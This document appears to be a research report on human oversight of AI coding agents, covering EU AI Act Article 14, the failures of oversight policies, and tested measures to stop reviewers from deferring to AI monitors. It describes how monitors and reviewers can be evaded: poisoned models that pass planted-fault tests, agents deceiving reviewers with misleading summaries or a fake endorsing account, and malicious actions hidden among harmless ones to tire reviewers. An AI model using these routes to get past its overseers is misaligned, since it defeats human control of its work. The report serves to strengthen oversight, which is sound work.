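The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of "automation bias", disregard or reverse the system's output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

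Awareness is a modest demand, because reviewers who know about automation bias can still follow the machine.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The reason given in the Act's preamble, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is that a false match has serious consequences for the person concerned. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match in these fields could do a great deal of harm.

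Having two people verify a match separately is better than having both sign one judgement, but their errors still won't be independent, because both will find close lookalikes hard to reject. Many of a face-recognition system's false matches may well be lookalikes, because the system selects people for their resemblance.

None of Article 14 applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed the date for its main list of high-risk uses to 2 December 2027. According to the National Law Review, the original date was 2 August 2026, and the list includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before these dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly,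 but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

A coding agent that edits a shop's login page does not obviously fit any of these categories. The company in the example probably has no duty under Article 14 to keep its merge reviewer, so it has to decide whether the reviewer is worth having.

### When oversight makes a bad system acceptable

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policies and concluded that requiring human oversight can do harm. Most research suggests that people cannot reliably do the checking these policies expect. The policies may therefore make a flawed algorithm seem acceptable without fixing it, and let vendors and agencies shift the blame to junior staff.

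Michigan's unemployment agency illustrates both sides of the argument. Crootof and colleagues report that its automated system accused people of fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of the system's accusations were wrong, compared with 44% when a person had reviewed the accusation. Review apparently helped a good deal, though the reviewed cases may have differed from the rest. But an agency should not run such a system at all if 44% of the accusations it reviews are still wrong. The state later settled a lawsuit by promising to involve people in every fraud decision.

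Green proposes that a government agency justify in writing its decision to use an algorithm, with evidence that any human oversight works, and obtain public approval before starting. A private company could adopt the evidence requirement without the public approval. A company that relies on human review to justify letting an agent edit login code should know how many planted login faults its reviewers find. The testers in Anthropic's study stopped only about one in seven dangerous commands, though their approval would have looked like oversight on paper.

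### Who would check the better machine?

The test assumes that the company knows how independent and how capable the new machine is. The company can measure both for ordinary misses by planting faults. Ghanem proposes that companies repeat the measurement whenever either model changes, because an update can change how much the models' misses overlap.

But planted faults reveal little about whether a machine has been compromised, so it could pass every such test and still fail along with the monitors on the one change that matters. Deterministic checks avoid this problem for the properties they cover, as long as nobody can tamper with them, but the login fault got through because nobody had written a rule about it.

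A human reviewer is useful here because poisoned training data can't plant a trigger in a person. This is a fairly strong reason to keep a person reviewing merges that change login code, and it rests entirely on people failing differently from AI monitors. It also depends on the reviewer being able to spot the fault, since the attacker may have chosen one that people overlook too.

The word "mainly" is therefore easiest to defend for the person who approves individual changes. That reviewer mostly contributes a chance of catching what the machines miss and some knowledge of what the company wanted, and both would lose much of their value if a better machine became available. The word is much harder to defend for people's role in the whole system. Even if the monitors never missed a fault, someone would still have to decide what the login system is for and answer to customers when it fails.

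## How can review be arranged so that people keep catching what AI misses?

A person who approves individual changes is useful as long as they catch some of what the monitors miss. They stop doing so if they defer to the monitors, lose concentration or believe someone who is deceiving them. Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty measures for keeping reviewers effective, but their position paper tests none of them. Other researchers have tested some of them, often in fields far from software.

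| Measure | Problem | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI's verdict | Deference | Experiments, with partial success |
| Reading the original evidence before a summary | Deference | An experiment on shopping |
| Making fewer, weightier decisions | Inattention | A simulation, and an experiment that changed other things too |
| Auditing samples | Inattention | Recommendation only |
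| Rotating reviewers | Inattention | Evidence that attention declines, but not that rotation restores it |
| Planting known faults | Inattention | Four years of airport data, as a way to measure skill |
| Confirming claims through a separate channel | Deception | Recommendation only |
| Limiting how an agent can contact its reviewer | Deception | Recommendation, with indirect evidence |
| Requiring two people | Deception | A reanalysis of decisions that people made alone |

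### Judging before seeing the verdict

A company can hide the monitor's comments until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. The reviewer then has to search the change without knowing that the monitor found nothing.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested this idea alongside two similar designs. In the study, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and explained it, but picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some people saw the suggestion immediately. Others gave their own answer first and could revise it after seeing the suggestion, others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and others saw it only if they clicked a button.

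When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion from the start identified the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people using the other three designs and 49% for people with no AI. The three designs recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy lost because of the suggestions. These figures combine the three designs, which did not differ significantly from one another, so we can't tell how well answering first works by itself. Accuracy over all the pictures hardly changed (57% against 56%), but people trusted the AI less and liked these designs less.

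People can also move towards the AI's answer after making their own judgement. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathology experts who had already made their own estimates moved about halfway to the AI's figure on average, and that its influence was stronger under time pressure. Yes-or-no answers may be harder to shift. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of urgent medical decisions, clinicians changed only two of the 31 correct answers they had given before seeing a wrong recommendation, though those who answered early may have been more certain. A merge decision is also yes or no, but a reviewer with only a vague worry could easily drop that worry after reading that the monitor found no problems.

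A company could prevent some of this drift by acting on the reviewer's first judgement. If the reviewer objects before seeing the monitor's comments, the change waits until someone resolves the objection, even if the reviewer has second thoughts. In the meal experiment, counting first answers might have kept accuracy on the AI's errors near 49%. That assumes people try just as hard on the first look when they know help is coming, which the mammography researchers doubted.

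If reviewers judge each change before seeing the AI's verdict, they have to look at every change twice, and they may like the AI's help less. Fogliato, Chappidi and Lungren (2022) found in *Who Goes First?* that participants reading medical images considered the AI's advice less useful if they had made a provisional decision before seeing it. For code review, the benefit is still a prediction. Ghanem hypothesizes that a reviewer's misses overlap more with the machine's when the reviewer sees the machine's verdict first, and proposes an experiment to test this.

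### Reading the evidence before the summary

A reviewer can also defer to the agent's description of its own work. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in online shopping in *First Impressions*. They showed 278 people four products, along with customer reviews and an AI summary. The reviews and the summary could each be positive or negative, and the researchers randomized which came first.

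The AI summary influenced people's opinions more when they read it before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either order. People said the reviews had helped them more, even in some cases where the summary had influenced them more, so asking reviewers whether a summary has swayed them may not reveal much.

Forming an opinion about a dog leash is very different from finding a fault in login code, but changing the order in which reviewers see information takes almost no effort. The merge reviewer could see the changed code and test results before the agent's description. A fixed program could list the files edited and permissions used, giving the reviewer a short overview that the agent did not write. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend checking agents' summaries against the raw logs of the agents' actions.

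Some summaries may be deliberately misleading. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks that use harmless-looking summaries to exploit reviewers' automation bias. Original evidence is long, so a company that requires reviewers to read it has to ask them to review fewer things.

### Making fewer decisions

Asking a person to check more actions can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, shows this with a simulation of 125 coding-agent actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge. A guard program scores each action for risk and sends those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 50 actions, but its reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further action, to a minimum of 20%.

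If the guard sends every action to this reviewer, 39% of the dangerous ones get through, compared with 22% if it sends only the riskiest 72%. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. If the reviewer tires after 25 actions and the guard forwards 88% of harmless actions, an attacker who adds 50 harmless actions has a 40% chance of success. If the guard forwards only 26% of them, the attacker needs about 100 to have any chance.

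Turan assumed the fatigue curve and tested no people, so the simulation shows that the effect is possible but not how large it is. Real reviewers also make mistakes when they are rested.

A company that asks reviewers for fewer decisions has to choose which ones to leave with them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports Microsoft's view that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to people. Impact is the safer criterion, because a monitor may be confident about the actions it misjudges. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, sending people the questions the model was least confident about barely improved accuracy.

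Reviewers could also concentrate on work that is unfamiliar to the model. When Zhu and colleagues added fixed code and three human decisions to an AI research process, the failure rate fell from 88% to 16% on historical Chinese population registers, which rarely appear in the published literature. On a much better-known survey of older adults, it fell from 64% to 20%. Each figure comes from only 25 runs, and the fixed code may account for some of the difference.

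### A day's attention budget

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a monitor flags 1% of them. One reviewer has time to examine 50 actions closely, at nearly ten minutes each. Twenty of the actions are bad, and the monitor flags 16 of these and misses four. Flagged actions go ahead unless the reviewer stops them. The reviewer recognises 80% of the flagged bad actions they examine but only 40% of the missed ones, which are harder to spot.

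If the reviewer instead tries to approve all 10,000 actions, each gets less than three seconds. The testers in Anthropic's study caught about 5% of dangerous commands late in a session, and did much worse on the commands that auto mode missed. We can therefore assume the reviewer catches 5% of flagged bad actions and 2% of unflagged ones, although both rates are probably too high at this speed.

| How the reviewer spends the day | Flagged bad actions caught per day | Missed bad actions caught per day |
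|---|---|---|
| Approving all 10,000 quickly | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Examining 50 flagged actions | 6.4 | 0 |
| Examining 40 flagged actions and 10 random unflagged ones | 5.1 | 0.002 |
| Examining 40 flagged actions and 10 unflagged ones from sensitive areas | 5.1 | 0.06 |

Examining only flagged actions catches the most bad actions overall, but it catches none of the four that the monitor missed, because they are among the 9,900 that the reviewer never opens. Unless a missed action caused visible harm, the company would also know only about the bad actions that the monitor had flagged, and the monitor would appear in its records never to miss anything.

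A purely random sample hardly helps. Each missed action has about a one in 1,000 chance of being among the ten that the reviewer opens, so the reviewer would catch one about every 620 days.

The last row assumes that 200 of the unflagged actions affect logins, payments or permissions, and that three of the four missed bad actions are among them. Sampling from those 200 catches a bad action about every 17 days. That is still slow, but finding one may let the company write a test that stops all similar faults.

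Quick approval appears to catch slightly more of the bad actions that the AI monitors missed, but only if the reviewer really catches 2% of them at three seconds per action. If the true rate is below 1.5%, the targeted sample catches more. Ghanem expects auditing a sample to catch more than approving every action when volumes are high, but this too is an untested hypothesis. In this example, it holds for bad actions overall, but it holds for those the monitors missed only if the sample is well targeted and the catch rate for quick approval is that low.

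Blocking flagged actions until someone clears them would help more than any of these schedules. All 16 flagged bad actions would stay blocked even if the reviewer never got to them. The reviewer could then spend the whole day on unflagged sensitive actions and catch a missed bad action about every three days. Harmless flagged actions would wait longer, though, and someone else would eventually have to clear them.

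Random audits are also a weak way to show that a monitor is safe. If a reviewer examines ten random unflagged actions on each of 250 working days and finds nothing wrong, the true rate of bad actions could still be as high as 0.12% (at 95% confidence), even if the reviewer recognises every bad action they see. That would be about 12 missed bad actions a day, three times as many as in the example.

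### Rotating reviewers

A company can also try to keep its reviewers from tiring. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter on security research, describes a study of airport screeners searching X-ray images of bags for prohibited items. Under a high workload, their detection rate had dropped by 2% after ten minutes and then declined faster. This supports limiting how long anyone screens at a stretch, but it does not show how much detection recovers after a break or a change of task.

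Code reviewers need time to understand a change, so they can't easily switch every few minutes. Limiting how many reviews they do in a row would suit them better. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks and alternating between work with and without AI. Both take up staff time, but alternating could also help engineers keep their skills.

### Planting known faults

Airports have a long-established way to find out whether screeners are paying attention. Threat image projection inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports a threat, the system immediately tells them whether it was a planted one. The system records hits and misses, and many countries require it, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

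Planting has two purposes. It measures how well people detect threats, and it makes threats less rare, which should counteract the low-prevalence effect.

There is good evidence that planting images of prohibited items in X-ray scans of bags measures how well screeners find real ones. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million planted images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system aimed to plant an image in 2.9% of bags. The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items, and screeners found 79% of these. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had almost 50% higher odds of finding a real item.

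Scoring screeners reliably takes many planted images. About 100 per screener were enough for a rough comparison, but Buser and colleagues recommend a stricter standard if the results affect someone's job, and meeting it took more than 200 on average. The number needed also rose over the years as screeners found more of the images, because a test that nearly everyone passes can't distinguish good screeners from average ones.

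If an engineer reviews 20 code changes a day and the company plants faults in 3% of them, the engineer would take about eight months to see 100 planted faults. The company could measure a whole team much sooner, and the team's result is usually enough to judge whether the arrangement works.

Buser and colleagues did not test whether planting makes screeners better at finding real threats. The rise in scores could reflect growing skill or familiarity with the images. Screeners also did better on planted images than on real items. They may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no planted image. A company that plants faults in code should therefore investigate every objection before it reveals whether the fault was planted.

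A fault planted in software could reach customers if the reviewer misses it, so the company needs to remove it automatically or change only what the reviewer sees, as Anthropic did with its permission prompts. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to do well on the measure without reviewing any better. They suggest giving reviewers who miss faults a break, a change of task or more training.

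### Making deception harder

An attentive reviewer who thinks independently can still believe a lie. Reviewers can guard against this by verifying claims through a separate channel, one that the sender of the message did not supply. If a message claims that the security team has approved a change, for example, the reviewer can look up the team in the company directory and ask. The attacker then has to control both channels. Arup's employee might have avoided the $25 million loss by calling the finance chief on a known number.

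The second route must be one the agent can't write to. An agent with access to both the company's email and its chat system could send a claim through one and confirm it through the other. Checking takes time and needs someone to be available, so it is most worthwhile for claims that would change the reviewer's decision. The argument for it comes from incidents like Arup's, and no one has measured its effect on code review.

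A company can also restrict how an agent communicates with its reviewer. It could accept comments only from accounts belonging to known employees or registered agents, which would have excluded the fake engineer who vouched for Mythos 5's code. It could limit the agent to one short description in a fixed format, forbid private messages, and require the agent to answer objections with a test the reviewer can run.

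The evidence for limiting the length of messages is indirect. In the experiments on political persuasion, AI lost its advantage over well-practised debaters when researchers limited its messages to human length and speed. A limit would also give an honest agent less room to explain a difficult change.

### Adding a second person

If a company requires two approvals, an attacker has to deceive two people. The second approval may also help with ordinary faults, depending on how the company combines the two reviewers' judgements.

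*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines an arrangement in which a person and an AI system judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides. The researchers simulated this using more than 41,000 existing decisions from ten datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer and faked videos. The arrangement was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice, and it needed the second person in 22–49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

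But when the AI was wrong, the arrangement was about 12 points less accurate than giving people AI advice, and 17 points less accurate than people working alone. If the first person had correctly disagreed with the AI, the second person supported them only 47% of the time, whereas people who received AI advice after making a correct judgement kept that judgement 80% of the time. The second person did badly because the cases the AI got wrong tended to be hard for people too.

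A tie-breaking vote is a poor choice for a company that wants to catch what its monitors miss. Suppose the first reviewer correctly objects to 40% of the bad changes that the monitors passed. If a second reviewer breaks each tie and supports 47% of those objections, the company stops only 19% of those changes. If either reviewer can block a change, it stops all 40%, plus any that only the second reviewer notices. But false alarms also add up, and two people have to read every change.

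Two reviewers might also each relax, expecting the other to be careful. Berger and colleagues combined decisions that people had made alone, so their results can't show whether this happens. The visual search experiments give reason for caution, because working in pairs did not solve the problem of missed rare targets.

Adding a second reviewer can make both less careful, which can cancel the benefit. If one reviewer working alone catches 40% of faults, a pair with independent misses does better as long as each still catches more than about 23%. The real threshold is higher because people tend to miss the same hard cases. A company can test whether pairs catch more by planting the same kinds of fault in changes reviewed by one person and by two. The two reviewers should record their judgements separately, so that neither can rely on the other's approval.

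### Measuring whether the reviewer adds anything

To measure what a reviewer adds to the monitors, a company needs faults that the monitors miss. It can create many faults, run the monitors on all of them, and then plant a mix of those the monitors caught and those they missed. Screening the faults with monitors first saves the reviewer's time, and running a monitor on a thousand test changes costs much less than paying a person to read them.

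Ghanem recommends calculating the coincident-failure ratio separately for each type of fault. An invented example shows why, using equal numbers of two types.

| Type of fault | Monitor misses | Reviewer misses | Both miss | Coincident-failure ratio | Reviewer's catch rate on missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked input | 10% | 50% | 5% | 1.0 | 50% |
| Logins and permissions | 30% | 60% | 27% | 1.5 | 10% |
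| Both types together | 20% | 55% | 16% | 1.5 | 20% |

The combined catch rate of 20% describes neither type well. This reviewer is a useful backup for catching unchecked input but adds little for login faults, where the company might do better with a specialist or a new automatic test. An attacker who knew these figures would choose a login fault, so Ghanem advises companies to keep the test faults secret and replace them regularly.

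Companies can also count overrides, where the reviewer rejects the monitor's verdict. Ghanem points out that someone who never overrides a monitor known to make errors is not really reviewing. But a higher override rate doesn't by itself show that the reviewer is catching those errors. If the monitor misjudges 5% of changes, a reviewer who overrides it on a random 5% of changes matches its error rate but catches only 5% of its errors. Companies should therefore count overrides separately for changes where they know the monitor is wrong and changes where they know it is right.

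The company can use the same planted faults to measure how many more faults reviewers miss because they defer to the monitor. It hides the monitor's comments on a random half of the faults until the reviewer has recorded a judgement, and shows the comments from the start on the rest. If hiding the comments raises the catch rate on faults the monitor missed from 25% to 40%, the company needs about 150 faults in each half to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Ten engineers who each review 20 changes a day, with faults planted in 3% of them, would review all 300 faults in about ten weeks.
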